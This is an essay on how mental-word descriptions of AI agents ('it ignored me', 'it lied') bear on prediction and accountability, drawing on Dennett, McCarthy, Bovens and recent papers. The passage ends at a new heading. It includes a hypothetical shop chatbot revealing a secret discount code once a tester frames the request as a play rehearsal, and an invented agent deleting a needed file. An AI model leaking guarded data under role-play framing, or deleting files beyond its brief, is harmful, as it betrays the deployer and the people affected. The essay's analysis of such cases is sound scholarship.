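# Intentional and anthropomorphic descriptions of artificial agents and their effect on accountability

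## What an intentional description is and what accountability requires

An intentional description explains behaviour by beliefs, goals or intentions. People routinely describe one another this way, and they do the same with software and robots, saying that a chatbot "lied", a coding assistant "refused" to stop or a trading program "wanted" to sell. Describing a machine this way is a form of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to something that is not human. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about whether such descriptions are ever literally true of machines and about how they affect accountability. Critics hold that talking about what a machine decided draws attention away from the people who built it, gave it access and profit from it. Defenders reply that such talk is often the best way to predict what a machine will do and to work with it, and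 that it need not shield anyone from accountability.

An invented case illustrates the vocabulary. An accountant at a design company asks a software agent to tidy a shared folder and keep whatever the company still needs. The agent runs a clean-up routine that deletes files that have "old" in their name and that nobody has opened for a year. One of them is a price list that a partner firm needs for a joint bid, and the partner misses the deadline.

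The accountant tells a colleague, "It ignored me." A technician reads the logs and reports that the clean-up routine matched the file. The partner firm's director writes an angry letter saying the company let the agent delete files without confirmation. The director is right, because some months earlier an IT manager had turned off the prompt for a person to approve each deletion.

The accountant gave an intentional description, while the technician gave a mechanistic one, which explains behaviour by training, code, inputs and outputs, without mental words. The director's letter is mostly about what the company did, with little about how the agent works. All three accounts can be true if "ignored" means only that the agent's actions did not follow the request.

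Philosophers call a mental state "intentional" when it is about something, so the term covers more than doing things on purpose. A belief that a file is out of date is intentional even if nobody ever acts on it. Both "it thought the price list was old" and "it meant to delete the price list" are therefore intentional descriptions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intentional stance" for the strategy of predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

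*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the many mental words used for AI into perception ("the model sees"), feeling, speech, thought, volition and independent action, with a remaining group for qualities such as creativity. These kinds overlap, and the line between mental and technical language is also blurry. The paper counts "The model predicts the next token" as plain technical language, although the verb applied only to people until engineers borrowed it. Grammar can also make a description anthropomorphic. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker, whatever the writer believes about chatbots.

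It is hard even to define an artificial agent without using intentional words. An artificial agent is a software system or robot that chooses actions towards a goal with limited step-by-step human direction. Here "chooses" and "goal" can mean only that the system selects among possible actions and that the selection tends towards some result. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) similarly defines agents as AI systems that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world, but "autonomously" is ambiguous. A column on the news site AIhub objects that computer scientists use the word for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while moral philosophers use it differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), an autonomous person in the philosophers' sense acts on authentic thoughts and motivations of their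 own. The folder agent is autonomous in the engineers' sense, but this doesn't imply that it is autonomous in the philosophers' sense.

Governments write this way too. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a critical review of legal and policy documents on such agents, quotes a New South Wales framework in which agents can "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously". The review argues that regulators who write like this are addressing a fiction when they should address engineering decisions that someone can audit. But the vocabulary alone does not establish that. A regulator could define agents as systems that "decide" and still order the companies behind them to keep logs and open them to inspection.

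### Descriptions of a machine and human-like design

Suppose the folder agent is named Pip and prints a message after the deletion, "Sorry, I thought you didn't need that one!" This apology is part of the product rather than somebody's description of it. Human-like design consists of features that makers give a product and that invite anthropomorphism, such as a name, a voice or first-person speech. The accountant's "it ignored me" is a description, and she might have said it of an agent that has no name and prints only file paths.

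In *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, Axelsson and Shevlin (2026) distinguish the two concepts by who is responsible for the human likeness. In anthropomorphism the perceiver attributes it to the robot, and in what they call anthropomimesis the developer builds it in. Research on robots has often left this distinction unclear. Axelsson and Shevlin cite a review of 57 studies from 2000 to 2020 that found seven different definitions of anthropomorphism, though the most common practice was not to define it.

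Human-like design and anthropomorphic description can each occur without the other. People anthropomorphise machines that are not human-like, such as printers, and an engineer can describe Pip entirely in terms of file names and permissions. Axelsson and Shevlin nevertheless expect that the design will usually encourage the attribution. They would also sometimes hold the developer responsible where the design is restrained, for instance when the users are children or people with cognitive impairments. A developer can also describe the product it designs, as when it advertises that Pip "understands what matters to you".

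None of this settles whether an attribution is mistaken. Many writers define "anthropomorphism" as a mistake, and Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) object to this in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*. They argue that regulators and companies treat users' perceptions of AI as errors to correct without having established grounds for doing so, when there is no settled account of what these systems are. A neutral definition is useful even if one doesn't accept their whole argument, because it lets one ask whether the evidence supports each attribution, such as "it deleted", "it ignored" or "it was sorry".

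### Causing harm, deserving blame, paying and answering

Several parties had a part in the loss of the price list. The developer is the software firm that built the agent and wrote the clean-up routine. The deployer is whoever puts a system into service and grants it access, here the design company. The user is the accountant, who gave the agent the task. One organisation can fill more than one of these roles, and "the deployer" may be a company of thousands in which one manager changed one setting. The partner firm suffered the loss but had none of these roles.

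The word "responsible" has several meanings. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* begins by separating them, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means having brought about an outcome, whether or not one is to blame. In the folder case, several parties share it. The agent's routine removed the file, the accountant's request started the routine, the developer chose the rule about "old" in a file's name, and the IT manager turned off the prompt. The agent can be causally responsible whether or not it has a mind, just as storms and worn brakes can.

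A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it is fitting to blame or praise them for it. Most accounts share three conditions: the person had a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it, was able to know and consider what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. The accountant does not meet the second condition, because she had asked the agent to keep what the company needed and nobody had told her that the prompt was off. If the IT manager had read the developer's warning against turning the prompt off and did so anyway to save time, it would be fitting to blame the manager.

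Responsibility is usually harder to assign in real cases. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner traced the accidents to software errors, poor testing, bad interface design and inadequate follow-up of earlier reports, and found it hard to blame any single person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Some fear that machines that learn will create a worse problem, a responsibility gap, in which it seems that no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

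Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear another legal consequence. It often depends on fault, but under strict liability a party must pay even if no one shows it was at fault. A contract can have much the same effect. If the design company had promised its partner to cover any loss from missing documents, it would owe the money even if the IT manager had done nothing wrong.

Accountability is the hardest of the four to define. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, ranks it among the "most imprecisely used ideas in AI governance". AI researchers most often borrow their definition from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European government, Bovens defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask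 questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist, and the consequences might be a fine or a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose any consequences, but Bovens argued that unless they are possible, the actor is only providing information.

On this definition, a company that posts its deletion logs on a website is transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular forum is examining it. Accountability begins when, for example, the board of the design company calls in the head of operations. She approved the agent on good advice and had no reason to suspect the setting, and nobody blames her. She must still explain why the company had no check on who could change the setting, answer the board's questions and wait for its verdict.

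So the accountant helped to cause the loss, the IT manager deserves the blame, the company pays and the head of operations has to answer for it. These roles could be divided differently, and one person's responsibility does not cancel another's. The developer may well have to explain to its customers why the routine relied on file names. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum recommended keeping accountability distinct from liability to compensate for a related reason. A search for the party who pays can stop as soon as the victim has the money, before anyone has looked at what the others did.

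*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), which applies Bovens's definition to AI, lists only people, groups and organisations as the actors who must answer, such as developers, deployers, manufacturers and users. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, extends the definition to AI systems themselves and finds that in too many cases people can neither question today's systems nor discuss their actions with them, let alone sanction them. Pip would meet part of this definition, since anyone can type "why did you delete it?" and get a fluent reply. But it is unclear what a penalty for Pip would be, and the reply may not be a true record of what happened. To establish what happened, the board needs evidence from the people who hold it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's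 tools for investigators.

### Mental words and named people

Accountability in Bovens's sense needs an actor. The board can call in the head of operations only after someone has worked out that she has something to explain, and the wording of a report might affect whether anyone does. It is easy to confuse whether a sentence uses mental words for the machine with whether it names the people who may have to answer. A sentence can do both, only the first, only the second, or neither, which gives four kinds of sentence.

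| | Names people who may have to answer | Names no such people |
|---|---|---|
| **Mental words for the machine** | "The company released an agent it knew would lie." | "The agent ignored the request." |
| **No mental words for the machine** | "The IT manager turned off the confirmation prompt." | "The system exhibited an error." |

"The system exhibited an error" is entirely mechanistic, but a reader can't learn from it who wrote, installed or configured the system. In "The company released an agent it knew would lie", "knew" describes the company in the ordinary way, while "lie" describes the agent and makes the sentence an intentional description. The sentence is still an accusation against the company.

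Writers on computing noticed long before today's language models that mechanistic descriptions can hide the people responsible. Donald Gotterbarn argued in 2001 that calling a programmer error a "bug" or a "computer error" discourages programmers from seeing the error as their own. Freire and colleagues similarly argue that the phrase "algorithmic bias" can obscure the human choices and skewed data behind a biased result.

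Hou and colleagues used a similar grid in their study. One axis is whether the verb is more human ("crafting") or less ("producing"), and the other is whether the AI appears as an agent or a tool. Their least anthropomorphic sentence is "AI is being used to produce content", which presents the AI as a tool but, because the verb is passive, leaves out who is using it. Elsewhere, their materials describe recommendation systems as algorithms "that companies use to make predictions". Both wordings count as free of anthropomorphism, but they differ greatly for accountability because only the second identifies the users.

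The second feature needs some care. "It ignored me" mentions a person, but only as the one wronged. "The accountant wiped the folder" names someone who had a causal part in the loss, but misplaces the blame. A name gives a forum a starting point, though it may be a bad one. The people also don't have to appear in every sentence, as long as they appear somewhere in the account. A report may open with "the agent ignored the request" and discuss the manager and the prompt in the next line.

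The grid separates two complaints about intentional descriptions. The first is about whether the mental words are accurate. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, warn that anthropomorphic descriptions risk masking important limits of the systems. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) makes the second complaint, that in policy such language can shift perceived agency away from developers, deployers and institutions. Cybernetic Forests' essay *The System From Nowhere* names the resulting talk of AI as a force that simply emerged, with its human designers left out. Writers can describe AI this way with or without mental words. Freire and colleagues, though wary of anthropomorphism in general, allow that mental terms can be useful shorthand if the writer makes their scope explicit.

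Whether a machine has goals, whether it can be responsible, and which people must answer for it are separate questions. A guard dog has goals, but its owner still answers for the bite. It remains unclear when mental words help people predict, correct and work with a machine, and when they hide the people behind it. If a description leaves those people out, we also have to ask whether the mental words caused the omission or the writer had never named them anyway.

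## Predicting a machine by its goals, and the charge of anthropomorphism

Mental words can help people predict what a machine will do. Someone who assumes that a chess program is trying to win can often guess its next move without knowing its code. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) based an account of belief and desire on this kind of prediction, using a chess-playing computer as his main example. He described three strategies, or stances, that a human opponent could use to predict the computer's moves.

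Taking the physical stance means predicting what a machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. An opponent could in principle trace the electrical energy through the circuits until the computer printed its reply, but there are far too many variables to do this in practice. People therefore mostly save the physical stance for breakdowns, for example to predict that a flooded computer won't play at all.

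Someone who takes the design stance predicts what a system will do from what each part is for, assuming that each part works as intended. A chess computer's opponent, given a copy of its program, could work out its next move by following the instructions. By 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way.

That leaves the intentional stance. The opponent assumes that the program is rational, meaning only that its design suits its goals. The opponent then works out what it ought to "believe", such as where the pieces stand, and what it ought to "want", such as checkmate, winning pieces and a sound defence. The prediction is that the computer will make the move that best serves those wants given those beliefs. Dennett said that anyone who dislikes the word "beliefs" can call them belief-analogues or an information store,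 because the name doesn't change the calculation.

These predictions can fail even when nothing has broken. The program may have a weakness that the opponent doesn't know about, the opponent may misjudge what information the program has, or several moves may be equally good. Dennett therefore expected the stance to be useful when the other two stances are impractical and there is reason to think the thing is well designed.

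The folder agent from the earlier example meets neither condition. An accountant who thought the agent wanted to keep whatever the company needed would have expected the price list to survive, while a technician who knew the rule about files with "old" in their name would have predicted the deletion. The goal the accountant attributed to the agent was a poor predictor because the rule served that goal badly, and the rule was simple enough to use directly.

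Dennett thought the same person could, without inconsistency, take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it. He conceded that the intentional stance is a sort of anthropomorphism, but called it "conceptually innocent" because it attributes only rationality, perception and action to the machine, not human feelings or pleasures. People can take this stance whether or not the machine is conscious or a moral agent. Dennett set further conditions for moral agency elsewhere.

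### What a thermostat believes

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979), the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", applied similar reasoning to much simpler machines. He argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and that it is useful if it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

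McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about whether the heat is on, about the weather or about its own beliefs. McCarthy also saw no need to say that it understands the concept "too cold", since the phrase belongs to our language, not the thermostat's.

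He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and he chose the example partly to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy. Ascribing the beliefs still helps a little, because thermostats measure temperature by different mechanisms and the three beliefs describe what those mechanisms have in common.

The gain is larger when a more complicated system goes wrong. When it became too hot upstairs in McCarthy's house, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that the room was cold, or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was. Both guesses were wrong. A stuck valve had kept a controller from shutting off the hot water. McCarthy made the same point about time-sharing systems, which let many people use one computer. If such a system won't run someone's program, it may "believe" that the user has just had a turn or has used up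 their quota. A technician can often test such guesses while knowing surprisingly little about how the system works inside.

McCarthy wanted people to ascribe each mental quality separately, so that a machine can have beliefs without having love, humour or a mind in general. He also preferred the smallest set of beliefs that accounts for the behaviour, which for a stone is none. Whether a machine has beliefs or goals does not depend on its complexity. He found it hard to ascribe either to a car, although a car is more complex than a thermostat.

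The philosopher Jonathan Bennett set a stricter standard for attributing goals in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal may seek food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells, and a physiological description is unlikely to show what these movements have in common. Bennett argued that the goal of finding food unites them and allows predictions that would otherwise be impossible. By this standard, the case for attributing goals to a thermostat is weak, since a single mechanism explains everything it does. The case is stronger for a software agent that finds a new route to the same result each time someone blocks the old one.

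### Useful fictions and real patterns

If it makes no difference whether we call the chess program's information "beliefs", a critic may conclude that the beliefs are a useful fiction. Dennett had compared beliefs to centres of gravity, points that physicists calculate but never find inside an object. The comparison satisfied almost nobody, with one critic replying that centres of gravity are convenient falsehoods and another that they are perfectly real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to say more exactly what makes such a thing real.

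Dennett began with six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. The same program had printed all six as a row of black bars, but with different amounts of random error. Sending a picture by listing every dot takes 900 bits. A shorter message would describe the bars and list the dots that don't fit. For him, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description. In the picture with the most errors, the list of exceptions is so long that describing the bars saves nothing, so there is no longer a pattern.

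Dennett's next example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell is off. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, and such a computer could play chess. An observer could predict this arrangement perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realised it was playing chess could instead find the best move and work out which cells would represent it. This prediction will sometimes be wrong, because the chess program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine. But the shortcut could not work unless the cells formed a pattern that the observer could exploit.

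Dennett admitted that this makes reality less tidy than some philosophers want. He imagined two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the same series of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes few. Both get rich, and there may be no ground for calling one pattern right and the other wrong. Similarly, an engineer and an opponent can describe the same chess program in different ways and both be accurate. Even a good intentional description leaves much open, and Dennett noted that in chess the stance can usually rule out only about ninety percent of the legal moves.

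The philosopher Jerry Fodor held the stricter view that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour comes from matching structures inside the head. This is hard to check in people, but researchers can examine the internal structures of artificial neural networks. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal record of the board, and when the researchers altered that record, the model's behaviour changed.

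Something inside the network therefore tracked the board and affected the network's behaviour. This is more than a convenient description by an observer, but still some way from a belief in Fodor's sense. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) grants that language models have rich internal representations but finds it unclear whether these play the right part in producing behaviour to count as beliefs or desires. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a position closer to Dennett's, on which an explicit internal representation may be enough for a belief but is not necessary. The choice between these views matters to the dispute over the word "deception" in AI research, because deceiving someone usually involves believing something different from what one says.

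### Testing a goal against a mechanism

A clever observer can find a goal for almost any behaviour. The observer could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground or, if it stops on a ledge, that it wanted to reach the ledge. Dennett noticed that people protect their explanations of one another similarly. When somebody does something unexpected, we first suppose that they hadn't heard or didn't know something, and only later doubt that they are rational. An explanation that can fit any result predicts nothing, so a fair test has to compare the goal-based explanation with a rival and penalise both for being too flexible.

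Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. In their terms, a device is a system that an observer describes directly by a rule for turning inputs into outputs. An agent is a system that the observer describes by what it is trying to achieve, together with the assumption that it usually takes the best available action. The observer works out how probable the observed behaviour would be on each view. If the two views start with equal probability, Bayes' rule gives

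P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where M_agent is the average probability of the behaviour over all the goals under consideration, and M_device is the average over all the devices. Both averages give more weight to whatever the observer considered likelier beforehand. Because they are averages, neither side gains much by including a huge number of hypotheses in the hope that one will fit.

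A hypothetical robot crosses an office building and comes to four junctions, each with three ways to go. Every time, it takes the way that leads to its charger. One hypothesis is that the robot has the goal of reaching the charger and takes the correct turn with probability 0.9. The other is that it turns at random, taking each way with probability 1/3. The four turns have a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, under the first hypothesis and (1/3)⁴, or about 0.0123, under the second. The evidence therefore favours the goal hypothesis by about 53 to 1. If the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, the goal hypothesis now has a probability of about 98 percent.

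Knowing the goal also makes the description more efficient in Dennett's sense. Describing four turns takes about 6.3 bits if they are random, but only about 0.6 bits for someone who knows the goal. The observer also has to specify the goal, however. If there were four equally likely destinations and the other three made these turns very improbable, naming the charger would take two bits, and the odds would fall to about 13 to 1. Choosing a goal after the fact from a long list can eliminate the advantage entirely.

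The odds also depend on the rival explanation. Suppose the charger lay to the left at all four junctions. A device with the rule "turn left", which also errs one time in ten, would explain the turns as well as the goal does, so the odds would be 1 to 1. Watching more left turns towards the charger would not help to distinguish the two explanations, but moving the charger would. If the charger is now to the right and the robot turns right, that turn has a probability of 0.9 under the goal and only 0.05 under the rule, assuming the rule's errors fall equally on the other two ways. One such turn favours the goal by 18 to 1, and two favour it by 324 to 1.

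Someone who assumes that the robot is heading for the charger will therefore predict its next turn better than someone who doesn't. The calculation gives no reason to think that the robot is conscious of the charger or understands electricity, since a robot without either capacity could make the same turns. It also doesn't establish who is responsible if the robot knocks somebody over on its way. The odds of 53 to 1 help explain why the robot was in the corridor, but they don't show who let it drive there or at what speed.

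Orseau and colleagues ran their test on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent description took one of the balloons as the triangle's goal. The device description used a rule that chose each direction from the last move and whatever was directly in front, and there were about 10¹⁴ such rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by hundreds of millions to 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by about 940 to 1. They still favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon and 36 would have been enough, because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple rule led there. A triangle that followed the walls looked as if it wanted to avoid them, but "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explained its path better.

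One result depended heavily on the observer's assumptions. The triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. An observer who assumed that an agent keeps the same goal would have judged the triangle a device. Once the researchers allowed for occasional changes of goal, the agent description was clearly more probable. They accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge. They also left out the design stance, so the test compares goals only with simple reactions, not with the documents an engineer would have.

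A thermostat is a borderline case under this test, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, included a network that could play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanistic description of that network is mostly a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. So a system that does no planning can still be easiest to predict by assigning it a goal.

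In *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance*, Stacy, Gabaldon and colleagues (2022) describe software that tries to explain unfamiliar events at a petrol station by analogy with known ones. If a customer runs away after a stranger approaches, the software can infer danger from an earlier case in which a customer fled a burning car. They note that an observed agent may be unaware of the reasons an observer finds for its behaviour, for instance when the behaviour was learned rather than planned.

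### Why people see minds in machines

Most people who say a machine wants something have not tested that claim. In a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched a film of moving triangles and circles and described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. Freire and colleagues discuss a possible evolutionary reason for this tendency, which the psychologist Justin Barrett used to explain religious belief. Mistaking a predator for a bush in the wind can be fatal, while the opposite mistake usually does little harm, so a creature that sees too many agents may survive better than one that sees too few.

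In *On Seeing Human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo gave an influential account of three factors that lead people to anthropomorphise. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind. People know more about being human than about being anything else, and a face or a voice makes that knowledge easier to apply. The second is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings, which should make people anthropomorphise a thing more when it behaves unpredictably. The third is the wish for social contact, which should make lonely people more likely to see human traits in pets or gadgets.

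All three can operate whether or not a machine has anything like a goal. The second comes closest to a justification, because people who want to predict a machine may look for goals that do predict it. But an explanation can satisfy the wish to understand without being right. People may call a computer spiteful when it crashes at random, for example, but this doesn't help them predict it.

Knowing how a machine works does not always remove the impression either. In *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Hawley, a physicist, recalls cheering on a small neural network as it learned to add binary numbers. He had written many programs that improve an answer step by step and had never thought of them as learning. His enthusiasm faded somewhat when he rebuilt the network's calculations in a spreadsheet, though mostly because the work was tedious. He felt much the same excitement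 two years later when he showed the code to students.

Researchers can also mislead themselves with the names they choose. In a 1976 article, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott attacked what he called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who labels the main part of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program should demonstrate. McDermott recommended calling that part G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it did some of the work of understanding. He thought that the General Problem Solver, a well-known early program, had caused needless excitement through its name alone.

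Dennett's stance is largely compatible with this advice. If someone gave every part of a chess program a meaningless name, an opponent would still predict its moves best by assuming that it is trying to win. The evidence that the office robot has a goal is that it turns towards a charger in a new place, not that its software has a variable called WANTS_CHARGER. McDermott's objection applies where the label is the only evidence, as it may be when a company calls a feature "reasoning" or "memory".

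In *Anthropomorphism in AI: hype and fallacy* (2024), the philosopher Adriana Placani makes the broader charge that anthropomorphism exaggerates what AI systems can do and distorts moral judgements about them, including judgements about responsibility and trust. The fallacy can be a factual error, attributing a human characteristic to a thing that lacks it, or an error of inference, drawing a conclusion without enough evidence. Whether someone makes either error depends on the particular claim. Good evidence supports the claim "It is heading for the charger", so it involves neither error, but concluding from it that the robot is to blame for a collision would be an error of inference. Placani's argument is weaker as a case against all mental words, and Bye and Kuhlmann's objection that nobody has yet settled what these systems are applies to confident denials as well as to confident attributions.

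Researchers in animal behaviour have argued about the same problem for more than a century. In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, against explaining an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. His fox terrier could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched the dog put its head through the railings repeatedly until it happened to lift the latch, so he saw no need to explain the skill by an understanding of latches rather than by trial and error.

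The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that such caution could go too far. He coined the word "anthropodenial" for rejecting in advance the idea that humans and other animals share characteristics. He argued that if two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, it is simpler to suppose that they have similar mental processes than that evolution produced the same behaviour twice by different means. By this reasoning, a chimpanzee that seems to console the loser of a fight may well be doing so.

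De Waal's argument from ancestry does not apply to machines. People and chatbots have no common ancestor, and a chatbot's training on human-written text offers another explanation for why it sounds human. A chatbot's "I'm sorry" is therefore much weaker evidence of regret than a similar gesture by an ape. Morgan's canon is also difficult to apply to machines, because it assumes that the lower explanation is the simpler one. For AlphaGo, the mechanistic explanation is enormously longer than a statement of its goal. Refusing on principle to attribute goals to machines would also make it harder to predict what they do, such as when a robot returns to its charger.

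### Speaking of roles, and speaking literally

Chatbots make the problem harder because they talk about themselves. To keep mental words while limiting what they imply, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, propose describing a chatbot as playing a part. In the simple version of this idea, it plays a single character, such as a helpful assistant, and one can say what that character believes or wants without saying it of the underlying language model. In the more accurate version, the model maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on, much as it does for a performer in improvised theatre.

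*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) compares claims about the character a model plays to claims about fiction. "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true within the stories, although Holmes never existed. In the same way, "the assistant wants to help" can be true within the role. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It permits anthropomorphic descriptions of a simulated person, because they help predict how that person will behave, but treats any such description of the model itself as a metaphor. The title of an earlier study stated that language models can downplay their cognitive abilities to fit a persona. The paper corrects this to say that, strictly, the models can simulate characters with various abilities.

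Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models* (2025), argue that much anthropomorphism arises through role-play, and they reject the claim that role-play is an antidote to it. A user may start by talking as if a chatbot had some ability, then act as if it did, and finally sincerely believe that it does. After one correct answer about insects, for example, the user thinks "the system understood that ants and termites are not closely related". Several answers later, the user thinks it understands insects like an entomologist and trusts it as a specialist. Ferrario and colleagues call this a social misattribution when playing the role properly requires abilities that the system lacks.

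The two sides are partly answering different questions. Shanahan and colleagues say what a careful description of a chatbot should mean, and a careful speaker can follow their advice. Ferrario and colleagues are concerned with ordinary users in the middle of a conversation. Drawing mainly on theories of human conversation and on examples, they argue plausibly that users will forget the frame, though it would take experiments to show how often. Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) is itself guarded on the point, mentioning the role-play proposal in a footnote as a counterpoint that would let people use anthropomorphic language with "a degree of impunity".

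Describing a system's behaviour as role-play has another limit once the system can act. Statements within a fiction have no effects outside it, but an agent that plays a ruthless trader may place a real order and lose money. Saying that it was only playing a role explains what kind of text the model was producing, but doesn't reverse the loss. Describing the agent as an actor can also hide the fact that somebody gave it the role and the trading account.

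The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think this caution is unnecessary. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that advanced language models literally have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from observations that most users would accept, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They then draw on ordinary connections between mental capacities, such as that answering a question normally involves knowing something, knowing something involves believing it, and acting involves intending. They reject the reply that a model is "just" predicting words, because a low-level description doesn't rule out a high-level one. A person can be described as a collection of cells and still have beliefs. They also don't think mistakes disqualify a model, since people make things up and reason badly too. They leave consciousness out of the argument.

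Much depends on whether "it answered my question" is a plain observation. If it is, the rest of the argument follows fairly easily. A critic such as McDermott would say that "answered" already assumes the conclusion, and that the user observed only the appearance of text that could be treated as an answer. Cappelen and Dever defend their starting point against the charge that it is metaphor or loose talk. Ordinary usage supports them, but people also ordinarily say that a vending machine refused a coin.

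Cappelen and Dever contrast language models with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' statements back into questions. They say the impression of talking to someone fades quickly with ELIZA but lasts with a modern model. Freire and colleagues also object that a model's accuracy can decline over a long conversation, and that a lasting impression could simply be a stronger illusion. The second objection shows that convincing conversation alone cannot settle whether the impression is correct, but it does not show that the impression is false.

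### Where goals predict language models badly

Prediction by goals works best when the goals stay the same. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* finds the intentional stance often helpful with language models, but notes that they are harder to predict than people or animals in two ways. Changes to the context easily change what a model appears to believe, and a model readily treats a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. A researcher who describes a scene to find out what the model would do may therefore have prompted it to play a particular character. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* lists as an open question how outputs that seem unstable can fit with the stable beliefs and desires that an agent needs.

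Suppose a shop tells its chatbot to keep a discount code secret. A tester asks for the code ten times, and the chatbot refuses nine times. The tester then adds that they are rehearsing a play together, and over ten more requests the chatbot refuses only once. Assume that the goal "keep the code secret" predicts refusal with probability 0.9 in both cases, while a cruder rule, "refuse unless the request is part of a story", predicts it with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The first ten responses fit both equally well, but the second ten favour the cruder rule by about 43 million to 1.

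A defender of the goal could amend it to say that the chatbot wants to keep the code secret unless it believes that nobody is really asking. This fits the results just as well, and it might be a good description if it also predicts how the chatbot responds when the request is framed as a film script or a dream. But if further small changes of wording keep requiring new exceptions, the goal becomes a list of prompts and responses and loses the brevity that made it useful.

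Goals can still help predict some systems built on a language model. A coding agent that keeps working until a program passes its tests may be easy to predict by that goal, even if its opinions about poetry change with the phrasing of the question. Freire and colleagues report a related difficulty in assessing moral competence, which is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without holding a stable one. A prediction based on goals should therefore specify which goal is stable, in which setting and under what changes of wording. McCarthy was similarly specific when he ascribed only three beliefs to a thermostat.

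Where small changes of wording matter most, knowing the chatbot's instructions and training is more useful than guessing its motives. The customer sees only the conversation, and so has little choice but to predict the chatbot by what it seems to want. The shop can read the standing instructions it gave the chatbot, and the developer may know from its own tests that talk of plays and stories weakens them. The shop and the developer can therefore also take the design stance, and if the code leaks, a forum can reasonably expect a better explanation from them than that the chatbot wanted to be helpful.

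## What it takes for a machine to disobey or deceive

Knowing a machine's goal can help people predict it, but saying that it "disobeyed" or "deceived" someone implies more than that it has a goal. Saying that a robot disobeyed implies that it registered an instruction, understood it to some degree and did something else, while saying that a chatbot deceived a customer implies that it had the truth available and led the customer away from it. People can usually observe only that the robot stood still, or that the customer came to believe something false. Both words are also accusations, so anyone who uses them needs evidence for what they imply beyond the observed behaviour.

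### Disobeying and failing to conform

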